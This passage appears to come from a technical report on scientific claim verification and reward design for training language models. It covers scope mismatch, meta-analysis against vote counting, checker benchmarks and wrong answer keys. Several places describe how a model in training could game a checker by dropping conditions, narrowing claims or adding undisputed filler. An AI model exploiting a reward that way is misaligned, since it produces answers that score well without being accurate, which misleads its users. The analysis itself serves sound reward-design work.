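A checker can also use PICO. One prompt in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) has a model list the four elements of a health claim before it gives a verdict. But listing the elements doesn't settle which ones matter. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts disagreed about claims that mentioned several populations, treatments or outcomes, because some experts considered every element and others only a few.

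### Papers that are narrower or broader than the claim

Wadden and colleagues used SciFact-Open, their collection of 500,000 abstracts, to measure how often a paper and a claim differ in scope. Annotators compared the scopes in 206 pairs of claim and abstract.

| Scope of the abstract | Pairs | Example claim | What the abstract covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the claim | 115 | Mitochondria play a major role in regulating calcium | The same |
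| Narrower | 53 | Teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals | Survival of women with gynecological cancer |
| Broader | 18 | Certain mutations in the gene NT5C2 are associated with relapse of one type of leukemia | Mutations in the gene and resistance to chemotherapy in general |
| Related but different | 20 | Near-infrared light penetrates deeper in one kind of microscopy | Another imaging technique |

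The scope differed in 91 pairs, or 44 percent. The 2025 survey *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* still treats differences in scope as an open problem. It notes that general and specific terms often share words, as "cancer" and "thyroid cancer" do, which makes them hard for a model to tell apart.

The annotators still had to label the mismatched pairs, and they followed a rule from FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset. The table compares the labels under that rule with those that would follow if the claim meant "always".

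| What the abstract shows | SciFact-Open's label | Label if the claim means "always" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim holds in a special case | Support | NEI |
| The claim fails in a special case | NEI | Refute |
| A broader version of the claim holds | NEI | Support |
| A broader version of the claim fails | Refute | NEI |

SciFact-Open's labels are correct if the claim means "at least sometimes", since such a claim is true if even one type of patient does better in teaching hospitals. All four labels change if the claim means "always". Most readers would probably take "teaching hospitals provide better care" to be about care on average, and a study of one group of cancers is little evidence for that. A reward that copied SciFact-Open's rule would therefore give full credit for turning a finding about gynecological cancer into a claim about all hospital care.

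### When a narrow finding supports a broad claim

Another claim in SciFact-Open is that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer. Most of the abstracts refute it, but one suggests that alcohol may lower the risk of thyroid cancer. Some invented numbers show how both can be right:

| Group of 10,000 people | Thyroid cancers | All cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-drinkers | 10 | 400 |
| Drinkers | 7 | 440 |

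The drinkers have 30 percent less thyroid cancer but 10 percent more cancer overall. The thyroid finding doesn't support a claim about cancer in general, because thyroid cancer is a small part of the total and alcohol affects other cancers differently.

Suppose trials find that a drug cuts the risk of an infection by a quarter in adults under 65, and a model claims that it does so in adults generally. The trials support the claim if there is no reason to expect the drug to work differently in older people. Guyatt and colleagues note that true differences between such groups are uncommon, so reviewers usually don't lower their certainty just because the trial patients were somewhat older or younger.

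This reasoning applies to relative effects. If 20 percent of older people would get the infection without the drug, cutting the risk by a quarter spares 5 people in 100. If only 4 percent of younger people would get it, the same relative effect spares 1 in 100. The claim that the drug "cuts the risk by a quarter" may therefore hold for both groups, even though "prevents five infections per 100 people" is true only of the older one.

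Some mismatches deserve more suspicion. Guyatt and colleagues single out trials in which patients didn't take the treatment as directed, trials that compared it with substandard care, and trials that measured a substitute outcome, such as a laboratory value, instead of one that matters to patients.

A claim that an effect differs between groups also needs evidence. According to *Core GRADE 3* (2025), a difference is more credible if it appears within the same trials, if a statistical test suggests it is not due to chance, and if the researchers predicted its direction in advance as one of a few hypotheses. Reviewers should report the groups separately only if the difference is credible.

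It can be hard to judge whether an effect differs between groups, as with the reflux claim in the example answer. Dividing the Cochrane review's risk ratio for children with reflux (0.65) by the one for children without (0.56) gives 1.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 4.8. The effect could be the same in both groups or several times larger in one of them. It would be accurate to write that "researchers have not found a difference", but the data are too imprecise to support "the benefit is about equal".

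### Whether checkers notice a change of scope

Current models don't often broaden a claim when they are given the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and quote the passage behind each claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported the claims. Overall, it found that 115 of the 7,049 claims with an exact quotation (1.6 percent) were broader than the quotation, for instance because they applied a recommendation for patients with diabetes to everyone. For Claude Opus 5, the figure was 9 of 645. Far more claims added some other detail missing from the quotation. The conditions were favorable, since the questions came from the guidelines themselves. The judge may also have missed some cases.

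Other experiments suggest that judges do overlook them. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of claims about the same passage, one worded as strongly as the passage allows and the other slightly too strongly. In 40 of the 198 pairs, the stronger claim broadened the scope. In one of these, the passage describes a trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, but the stronger claim is about patients with status epilepticus in general. In the other pairs, the stronger claim changed the hedging, turned an association into a cause, made an old finding sound current or made a number too precise.

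Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each claim separately. When the prompt asked only whether the passage supported the claim, they failed to score the careful version higher than the overstated one in 47.2 percent of cases. These failures include ties, which give a model in training no reason to prefer the careful wording. When the prompt asked whether the passage justified the strength of the claim, the failure rate fell to 24.5 percent. Naming the five kinds of overstatement in the prompt did not reduce it further. These rates cover all five kinds together.

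This may be due to the shortcut that Liu and colleagues looked for, which is checking only the most prominent part of a claim. To write false claims with a correct main point, they had GPT-5-mini break down the evidence for a true claim into plain facts, statements about how the facts relate, and conclusions. The model then changed one relation or conclusion, left the facts alone, and wrote a new claim to match.

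For example, one breast cancer trial accepted only Japanese women with tumors larger than 2 centimeters and a particular tumor type. A new claim about the trial has the right tumor size and type but allows women of any geographic or ethnic background to enroll. The claim is internally consistent, but one of its less prominent conditions contradicts the evidence.

The table gives results for four of the eight commercial models on claims about clinical trials, with about 200 claims of each kind.

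| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |

Across the eight models, the drop from ordinary to new false claims ranged from 5 to 14 percentage points for clinical trials, 2 to 15 for tables and 5 to 27 for charts. Larger models did better but still did worse on the new claims than on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 rejected 93.6 percent of the ordinary false claims about trials and 73.4 percent of the new ones. Rewriting ordinary false claims to be as long and formal as the new ones made little difference, so the style of the new claims doesn't explain the drop.

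GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more of the new false claims in the table but also rejected more true ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they reject a claim, not in how well they reason.

Telling the models how the facts fit together helped them reject more of these claims. Liu and colleagues see this as further evidence that models have trouble combining facts, but some of the added statements nearly give away the answer. For the breast cancer trial, one added statement is that only Japanese women are eligible. A single sentence of the trial report also refutes the claim being tested, so a model that accepted the claim would have failed to check a condition rather than to combine several facts.

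Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn the shortcut from scientific text, where a claim whose main point is supported is nearly always right in its details too. They didn't test this idea. When they trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on their new claims, it began to reject more claims of every kind instead of reasoning better. A single researcher with a computer science background vetted all the new claims, so a few of the clinical ones may be mislabeled.

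### Whether two findings conflict at all

Of the 81 claims in SciFact-Open with at least two evidence abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting abstracts. Wadden and colleagues found that the abstracts often conflicted because they covered different things. One abstract reports that women with gynecological cancer survive longer when treated at teaching hospitals, while another concludes that teaching status alone doesn't markedly change patients' outcomes overall. On the claim that weight-loss surgery harms mental health, one abstract reports more self-harm and more use of psychiatric services after surgery, while another reports fewer symptoms of depression and higher self-esteem. All four findings could be true, because studies only really conflict if they are comparable and still disagree.

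A checker has to decide which findings are comparable before weighing them. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested this step with a logic puzzle in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*. In the puzzle, several laboratories have run some of the same experiments, but a copying accident has reversed every result from some of the laboratories, so that increases appear as decreases. The model has to work out which laboratories have reversed records.

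When two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, the accident reversed either both records or neither. When they report opposite directions, it reversed exactly one. Let *x* be 1 for a reversed record and 0 for a correct one. Three laboratories might give these constraints:

*x*(A) = *x*(B), *x*(B) = *x*(C), *x*(A) ≠ *x*(C)

They can't all hold, because the first two imply that *x*(A) equals *x*(C). The best answer is the one that satisfies the most constraints.

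The real puzzles had 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. Of these constraints, 22 came from shared experiments and two from laboratories whose status the models were told. In each of the 48 cases, the best answer satisfied 23 constraints, a rival satisfied 22, and no other answer satisfied more than 21. The models received either the constraints themselves or 44 short laboratory reports that implied them. The reports didn't identify which of them described the same experiment.

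Zeevi and colleagues then reversed pairs of reported results, which changed the biology but kept the logical constraints the same. For example, if one laboratory reports a rise and another a fall, reversing both reports leaves the laboratories in disagreement. By choosing which pairs to reverse, the researchers could make the rival answer fit expected biology either much better than the best answer or about equally well. The table shows how often two models found the best answer.

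| What the model received | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints themselves | 96% | 90% |
| Reports in which expected biology favored the rival | 27% | 65% |
| Reports in which expected biology favored neither answer | 79% | 77% |
| Reports favoring the rival, with a request to put the problem in formal terms | 44% | 88% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 92% | 85% |

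Claude Opus 5 chose the rival answer in 34 of the 48 cases where expected biology favored it, but only once where expected biology favored neither answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference between the two kinds of report could be due to chance.

Claude Opus 5 could solve the logic, and its score of 79 percent on the neutral reports suggests that it could usually find the matching experiments without help. Adding the extra sentence didn't reveal which reports belonged together or change the biology, but it eliminated most of the errors that remained after the request for a formal version. Without that sentence, the model may have treated the reports as separate evidence about biology instead of comparing them in pairs. Zeevi and colleagues saw only the final answers, so they can't confirm this.

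The reports were also artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write them and supplied the directions that counted as expected biology. In real research, surprising results can be a reasonable ground for doubting a record, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always better science. But a checker with this tendency could explain away a well-supported result because it was unexpected. Zeevi and colleagues recommend that a checking system show which findings it compared and what it inferred from each comparison, so readers can see how it reached its verdict.

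### Scope in the reward

Scoring instructions can address scope. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) instructs annotators to penalize claims that generalize beyond what the experiment tested, and *FindLink* (2026) treats going beyond a study's population, intervention, endpoint or setting as a distinct type of error. A training program still has to convert the mismatch in scope into a numerical score.

A program can check a claim against a study by comparing each condition separately. Suppose a model claims that long-term antibiotics reduce repeat urinary infections in adults compared with a placebo, and the program finds only the Cochrane review of children. The intervention, comparator and outcome match but the population doesn't, so the claim scores 3/4. If the model leaves out "in adults", only three conditions remain and all of them match. The program has to treat a missing population as "everyone",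 or the vaguer claim will score higher.

A stricter reward would give credit only if every condition passes, but this penalizes precise claims. Suppose the checker recognizes a correct condition 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. A true claim with one condition then passes 95 percent of the time, but one with five passes only 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, of the time. The model would learn to leave conditions out. Averaging over the conditions removes this penalty, since the expected score is 0.95 in both cases, but it gives 4/5 to a five-condition claim that is wrong only about the outcome. The conditions probably need different weights, so that a small difference in age lowers the score less than a different outcome does.

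Alternatively, the checker can rewrite the claim to fit the evidence and score how far the original is from the new version. Wadden and colleagues proposed the rewriting step and released 91 examples. The rewritten teaching-hospital claim is "Teaching hospitals provide better gynecological cancer care than non-teaching hospitals."

Counting the PICO elements that changed would measure distance better than counting changed words. That rewrite adds only two words but narrows the claim from all of medicine to a small part of it, while changing "kids under five" to "children younger than five" replaces most of the words and leaves the scope alone. Having a judge score both versions against the same evidence and using the difference would also be better than counting words, but it depends on the skill that Wang and colleagues tested. A judge that fails to prefer the careful version a quarter of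 the time would often miss the overstatement.

With both methods, a model can also avoid being marked wrong by narrowing every claim. A claim that begins "In 16 trials found by July 2018, with 2,036 children..." will match the Cochrane review but may not answer the question. The reward therefore has to depend on how well the claim's conditions fit the question as well as the papers.

Sometimes no study matches the question. Guyatt and colleagues describe a guideline on pancreatitis in children that based its antibiotic recommendation on studies of adults, because there was very little evidence in children. A model that answers a parent's question with "This comes from studies of adults, because there are very few in children" has described the scope correctly and should get full credit, even though the parent asked about children.

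## Findings on which studies disagree

A contested finding is one on which comparable studies disagree. No single paper can settle it, so the checker needs a consensus verdict, which describes what all the relevant papers show when taken together.

### Why counting papers misleads

The simplest way to get a consensus verdict is to judge each paper separately and go with the majority. This method, called vote counting, can miss an effect that the same papers show clearly when taken together.

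Suppose three trials of equal size compare a drug with a placebo, and each finds a risk ratio of 0.78, or 22 percent fewer infections. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is 0 if the drug makes no difference and negative if it lowers the risk. Here the logarithm is −0.25. Suppose its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is 0.15 in each trial. Dividing the logarithm by its standard error gives *z*, and by convention a result is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

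| | Log risk ratio | Standard error | *z* | Risk ratio (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trial alone | −0.25 | 0.15 | −1.7 | 0.78 (0.58 to 1.04) |
| All three pooled | −0.25 | 0.087 | −2.9 | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.92) |

Suppose three abstracts about a drug each report "no significant difference". A checker that reads them one at a time will probably return "not enough information" (NEI) or "refute" for each, and counting those results as votes will produce a verdict against the drug.

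The second row comes from a meta-analysis, which combines the estimates and gives the more precise ones more weight:

*weight* = 1 / *standard error*²

*pooled estimate* = sum of (*weight* × *estimate*) / sum of *weights*

*pooled standard error* = 1 / √(sum of *weights*)

Pooling three equal trials reduces the standard error from 0.15 to 0.15/√3, or about 0.087. The estimate stays the same, but chance is now an unlikely explanation for it.

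More trials of this size would make vote counting worse. If the true effect is −0.25, each trial has a 38 percent chance of a significant result. The chance that most of the trials are significant falls from 33 percent with three trials to 12 percent with 25. Pooling the 25 trials would give a *z* of about −8.

Vote counting can also suggest an effect that isn't there. Suppose two small trials of a drug each report a log risk ratio of −0.50 with a standard error of 0.25, which is just significant, and a large trial reports 0 with a standard error of 0.05. The count is two to one for the drug. But the large trial has a weight of 400 and the small ones have 16 each, so the pooled risk ratio is 0.96, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.06.

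The trials in these examples estimate the same effect, but two trials of a cholera vaccine apparently don't. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their results from a Cochrane review. The trials found risk ratios of 0.24 (0.19 to 0.30) and 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74). Both show that the vaccine works, but their estimates of how well it works differ by far more than chance would explain.

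The formula above would give 0.32 (0.27 to 0.38), a narrow range that excludes both trials' estimates. Cochrane's reviewers instead used a random-effects model, which adds the estimated variation between trials to each trial's own uncertainty before computing the weights. They got 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81). The wider interval is a more accurate summary, and it affects which claims a checker should accept. Both trials support the claim that the vaccine reduces cholera, but the claim that it prevents three quarters of cases matches one trial and contradicts the other.

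### What pooling can't repair

Pooling reduces chance error, but it doesn't remove errors that the trials share. Suppose the drug's true effect in the first example is −0.10, and each trial exaggerates it by 0.15 because the doctors knew who was taking the drug. Adding more trials would only make the pooled estimate more precise around the wrong value of −0.25. This is why reviewers rate the risk of bias in each trial, as GRADE requires, before they trust the pooled estimate.

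Unpublished trials cause a similar problem. If three more trials of the same size found no effect and were never published, all six together would give a log risk ratio of −0.125, half the published figure. A checker that searches only published papers cannot include the unpublished trials.

The formula also assumes that the studies are independent. If the three papers report on the same patients, there is really only one trial, and *z* stays at −1.7. When the errors of the three estimates have a correlation of *r*, the pooled standard error is

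0.15 × √((1 + 2*r*)/3)

With *r* = 0.5 it is 0.12 and *z* is −2.0, so the evidence is much weaker than it looks.

In *AutoVerifier*, Du, Dinh and colleagues (2026) built a checker that gives less weight to sources with shared authors, shared institutions or close citation links. They tested it on a disputed claim that a quantum computer had solved certain optimization problems faster than ordinary software. The checker collected the original paper, four papers that supported it, three rebuttals, two benchmarks and an evaluation framework. Each supporting paper had at least four of the original paper's six authors. By a simple count, five papers favor the claim and three dispute it, but the five come from essentially one group, and the rebuttals were independent of it.

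The checker also found a reason for the disagreement. The reported quantum runtimes of 0.2 to 2.2 seconds left out about 2 seconds of preparation, enough to erase most of the claimed speedup. A count of abstracts would not have revealed the omission or its effect on the speedup. However, this is only one case, and Du and colleagues had no answer key to score it against.

### ProClaim-eval: what the experts concluded

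Most tests of checkers measure whether they can tell what one abstract shows. ProClaim-eval, a dataset from *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (October 2026), tests whether they can identify the consensus verdict. Its 718 claims come from five expert-maintained databases covering molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, and its labels are based on the curators' decisions. For example, a claim that an object is a planet orbiting a certain star is labeled "support" if the NASA Exoplanet Archive lists the planet as confirmed, and "refute" if astronomers published it and later showed it to be a false positive.

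The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 of the biological claims. When they gave it a single abstract that the experts had used as a reference, its verdict matched the label 60.3 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 52.2 percent when it read five abstracts from a search instead. It returned "refute" too often in both set-ups.

This is probably partly because the instructions count a lack of supporting evidence as refutation. The model seems to have applied that rule after reading only one to five abstracts. The result still shows that an expert's own reference often isn't enough to recover the expert's conclusion.

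One of the two things the checker ProClaim adds to an ordinary search agent is an evidence record, kept in a file outside the model's working text. For each paper the agent retrieves, a small model extracts the facts that bear on the claim, and the program saves each fact with its source and a label of "support", "refute" or "neutral". The agent reads this record before it writes the next query.

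The other is a stopping judge, which scores from 0 to 1 whether the record is enough for a verdict. The agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. The judge is a tiny neural network trained on SciFact-Open. It uses ten features of the record, including how relevant the papers are and whether they tend to support or contradict the claim.

The table compares ProClaim with two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and Codex, which had the same search tools. All three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and "uncertain" counted as a failure to agree.

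| Subject of the claims | Number | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 305 | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Interactions between proteins | 101 | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Gene regulation | 125 | 72% | 82% | 79% |
| Planets outside the solar system | 102 | 66% | 55% | 57% |
| Excited states of atomic nuclei | 85 | 52% | 22% | 19% |
| All | 718 | 73% | 68% | 68% |

ProClaim's overall lead is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from the 85 nuclear physics claims, where the general agents mostly answered "uncertain". None of the three did well on those claims, since 77 of them are labeled "support" and a program that always gave that answer would score 91 percent. Without them, the lead shrinks to about one percentage point, and ProClaim used several times more computation.

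The evidence record has stronger support than the stopping judge. On a sample of 200 claims, the researchers gave the same model the same retrieved papers in different forms. It agreed with the experts 77 percent of the time when it read the extracted facts, 70 percent when it read full texts and 65 percent when it read abstracts. The stopping judge is harder to assess because a judge that returned random scores reached about 70 percent agreement, compared with 77 percent for the trained judge and 65 percent when the agent was told to use all four rounds.

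ProClaim-eval also contains less disagreement than its purpose suggests. For example, a gene regulation claim is labeled "support" only if at least five papers agree on the direction, and "refute" only if every sentence the curators collected contradicts it. These claims test whether a checker can gather scattered evidence, not whether it can weigh conflicting studies. ProClaim labels each fact in its record but doesn't combine effect sizes, so it would probably record the three trials from the first example as three neutral or refuting facts.

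### Reproducing the conclusions of systematic reviews

Polzak and colleagues tested more directly how well models weigh evidence. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher with one treatment than with another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used, so it doesn't have to search, and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

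The annotators kept a question only if the available texts could support the reviewers' answer. Studies with usable numbers had to make up at least 75 percent of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. Each review had at most 12 studies.

Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4 percent of its answers correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4 percent. Medical fine-tuning didn't help, and size beyond 70 billion parameters helped little. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a baseline and little evidence of what current models can do.

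Accuracy rose with the certainty that the reviewers had assigned to the evidence and with the share of studies that individually pointed to the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when all of the studies did and 41 percent when none did. Some of that gap comes from the method, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study showed. If a question has only one source and the model misreads it, the question is counted as one where no study agreed.

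One question that every model got wrong drew on two trials that tested whether a drain after surgery prevents fluid-filled cysts. One trial reported more complications with drains but less free fluid, and the other found no significant difference. Cochrane reviewers pooled the numbers and found no significant difference overall. DeepSeek V3 listed the conflicting results correctly but answered "uncertain effect" without trying to combine them.

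More often, the models were too sure. They did worst on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect". For example, a trial in schools compared daily COVID-19 tests with self-isolation. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All the models missed this. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem, although it had the full text.

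Polzak and colleagues then told the models to identify each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's score dropped by nearly 20 points. Naming a weakness in a study seems easier than deciding how much it should change the conclusion.

The answer key has a weakness too. When reviewers wrote "no significant difference", the annotators recorded "no difference". But the confidence interval may still include a useful benefit, as it did for each trial in the first example. A model that answered "uncertain effect" for that reason would be marked wrong.

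### Measuring whether an answer admits the conflict

An answer about a contested finding can also be judged on whether it tells the reader that the sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, designed a measure for this. A program splits the answer into claims, and a language model labels every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

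- **Conflict count:** the share of claims that have at least one supporting source and at least one contradicting source.
- **Conflict ratio:** for each claim, the number of contradicting sources divided by the number of supporting and contradicting sources together, averaged over the claims.

A source counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. This rule rewards sentences that report both sides of a disagreement. For example, if three abstracts on preventive antibiotics in children report fewer infections and a fourth reports no effect, all four count as supporting a sentence that states both results.

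| Claim in the answer | Supporting | Contradicting | In conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics reduce repeat infections | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Most studies found that antibiotics reduce repeat infections, but one found no effect | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Antibiotics increase repeat infections | 0 | 4 | No | 1 |

The last row shows why the conflict count can't be used as a reward by itself. If every source contradicts a claim, the sources don't conflict with each other, so the claim gets a perfect score. Undisputed filler claims also improve both scores, just as they raise claim precision.

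Liu and colleagues tested the labeling step on 2,293 claims with sources attached. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether a claim was in conflict 93 percent of the time. However, many of the conflicts came from passages that earlier researchers had altered to say something false, such as a wrong founding date. Accuracy was 92 percent on the 434 claims about genuinely disputed questions, but 84 percent on the ones among them that had no conflict. The sources were mostly web pages and encyclopedia text, and papers that disagree about an effect size will probably be harder to label.

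Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 disputed topics, using sources known to disagree. About half of the claims were in conflict. Asking the models to consider all perspectives lowered that share by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and a longer list of rules about hedging and attribution made one model worse. They suspect this is partly an artifact of the scoring. If a report states in one sentence that study A found a benefit and in the next that study B didn't, the program scores them as two one-sided claims.

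Feeding the detected conflicts back to the model worked somewhat better. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, four models answered using web pages, were shown which of their claims conflicted, and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the second attempt corrected 37 of the 50 wrong answers that had a conflict and made 5 of the 171 right ones wrong.

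In one case, feedback made a correct answer wrong. The model had first said that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore. The feedback cited several pages that said chewing it was also illegal, and the model switched to the majority view.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmark answer keys can also conflict with the literature. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, used AI and human reviewers to compare the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers with published papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 percent of these answers were incorrect or misleading according to the literature.

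*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by the benchmark's creators, which put the rate at about 18 percent for questions in these fields and 15.4 percent for all the public questions. Both FutureHouse's count and the creators' could be right, because FutureHouse asked whether papers contradict the answer, while the creators measured how often experts disagree with it. A single paper can contradict an answer that most experts accept, so FutureHouse's test may flag some findings that are merely contested.

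Either rate is high, and the way the benchmark was built helps to explain it. The organizers kept a question only if leading models failed it, and they didn't require reviewers to check an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. Filtering by difficulty concentrates errors, because a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key appears to have failed. Suppose 5 percent of submitted keys are wrong, models fail all of those questions, and they fail 20 percent of the rest. The share of wrong keys among the questions that survive is

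0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.21

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the whole benchmark with outside experts. It confirmed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143, and labeled 689 uncertain because the experts couldn't settle them. Many revisions changed only the explanation, so these counts don't imply that three quarters of the answers were wrong. On the items where the question or answer changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20 to 50 percent. Part of the increase may be circular, because the experts saw the models' answers while deciding what to correct.

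Some corrections are themselves debatable. In one technique, a draft model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. One question is how often the second model accepts if the two are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly always, which is right in theory, but the original answer may describe real machines better.

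A wrong answer key does more damage in training than in testing. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, seven of them right, and the eighth matches a wrong key. Under GRPO, the wrong answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each right answer gets about −0.4, so the model learns the error. If none of the eight matches the key, the question wastes computation but does no harm. The damage is greatest when the key contains a common mistake that the model sometimes repeats.

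A literature check could catch some of these wrong keys before training starts. It could also replace a correct key with a wrong one if the checker found the one dissenting paper, so it is better to ask an expert when a paper contradicts a key.

### How to reward an answer about a contested finding

A developer could reward a claim whenever the evidence as a whole favors it, ignoring any evidence against it. This is simple and works well when the evidence is lopsided, but otherwise it trains overconfidence, because the program records a claim that is 75 percent likely as simply true. The verdict may also be wrong if the developer decides it by counting the studies on each side.

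Another option is to leave contested claims out of the score. Zhai and colleagues did something similar when they put 689 questions in a separate set. This avoids rewarding false certainty, and it may be the best choice when a checker can't distinguish real disagreement from its own misreading. But the model then isn't penalized for stating either side boldly, or rewarded for saying that the trials disagree when that is the correct answer.

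The third option gives credit for reporting the disagreement in proportion. Let *s* be the probability that a careful review of all the evidence would give the claim, and let *q* be the probability that the answer conveys. A Brier-style reward with *s* as its target is

1 − (*q* − *s*)²

The table shows the reward for a contested claim and for one that is nearly settled.

| How the answer presents the claim | *s* = 0.75 | *s* = 0.97 |
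|---|---|---|
| Certain (*q* = 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| In proportion (*q* = *s*) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evenly disputed (*q* = 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.78 |

A claim can be 50 percent likely because two large trials conflict or because nobody has studied it, so the reward should require the answer to give the reason as well as the probability. The bigger difficulty is finding *s*. The models that Polzak and colleagues tested often failed to reach the reviewers' conclusion even when given the right studies. For now, a developer would probably have to take *s* from existing systematic reviews, which cover only some questions and go out of date.

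### The objection of false balance

Critics of balanced reporting have long complained that it can make a fringe view look like half of a debate. Rewarding a model for acknowledging disagreement could train it to do the same, especially if the reward is based on the conflict count. If nine sources support a claim about vaccine safety and one contradicts it, the claim counts as conflicting, and the model can improve its score by adding that some sources dispute it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all sources equally, so a conspiracy website counts as much as an authoritative reference.

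A reward based on proportion partly addresses the objection. In the table, presenting a nearly settled claim as evenly disputed lowers the reward by 0.22, while leaving out the small remaining doubt barely lowers it. The reward therefore does little to encourage mentioning a fringe view and strongly discourages giving it equal space.

That reply works only if the proportion reflects the strength of the evidence. If *s* were the share of papers, anyone could shift it by publishing many weak ones, and the four supporting papers in the quantum computing case would count in full. The obvious remedy is to weight papers by precision, risk of bias and independence, but there is little evidence yet that a model can do this unaided. When Liu and colleagues had a model rate the trustworthiness of its sources before answering again, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 percent.

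Weighting also draws the opposite objection, that it gives too little weight to minority views that later turn out to be right. A reward can't identify those views in advance, but it can separate dissenting results from dissenting opinions that have no data behind them. A dissenting result from a sound, independent trial should move *s* and deserves a sentence in the answer, while an opinion without data should not move *s* and doesn't need a mention.

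## Outdated, retracted and unreplicated findings

Current studies can disagree with each other. Search indexes also include papers that researchers no longer rely on, and some true claims are too recent to appear in any paper. A checker that ignores dates can accept a false claim because an outdated paper supports it, or reject a true one because no paper has reported it yet.

| Kind of finding | What happened | Likely verdict if the checker ignores dates | Better treatment |
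|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded | Stronger evidence changed the conclusion | Support for the old conclusion | Use the newer evidence |
| Retracted | The journal withdrew the paper | Support, if the abstract is still in the index | Ignore the paper and look for other evidence |
| Failed to replicate | Other researchers repeated the study and got a different result | Support or refute, depending on which study the search finds | Weigh both studies |
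| Too new | No paper in the index reports it yet | "Not enough information" (NEI), or refute if it contradicts older papers | Search again, or leave it out of the score |

Only the first row necessarily involves a change in what the evidence shows overall. A retraction removes the support that one paper gave a claim, but the claim may still be true. If a journal retracts a drug trial because the researchers invented patients, the retraction doesn't show that the drug fails.

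### How often medical conclusions change

In 2011, the Cochrane review of preventive antibiotics in children concluded that the question needed large, properly randomized, double-blind trials. The answer "nobody knows yet" would have been right then, but it was out of date by 2019, when the updated review found a possible small benefit.

Such changes are common among reviews that get updated. Vladika and colleagues collected Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024 and found 1,535 questions with at least two versions of the review. The verdict changed for 512 of them, or one third. The table compares the earlier and latest verdicts on these 512 questions.

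| Version of the review | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 152 | 123 | 237 |
| Latest | 221 | 131 | 160 |

Most often, the verdict changed from NEI to a definite one, but some questions went from a definite verdict back to NEI. The rate of one third doesn't apply to all reviews, because another 12,122 had never been updated and nobody knows how many of their conclusions would change.

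The 512 questions form a dataset called MedChangeQA. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models to answer them from memory, then compared the answers with both sets of verdicts. They also gave five of the models the first abstract that PubMed returned for each question. The table shows the average F1 over the three labels for those five, in percent.

| Model | Earlier verdicts | Latest verdicts | Latest verdicts, with one PubMed abstract |
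|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 39.6 |
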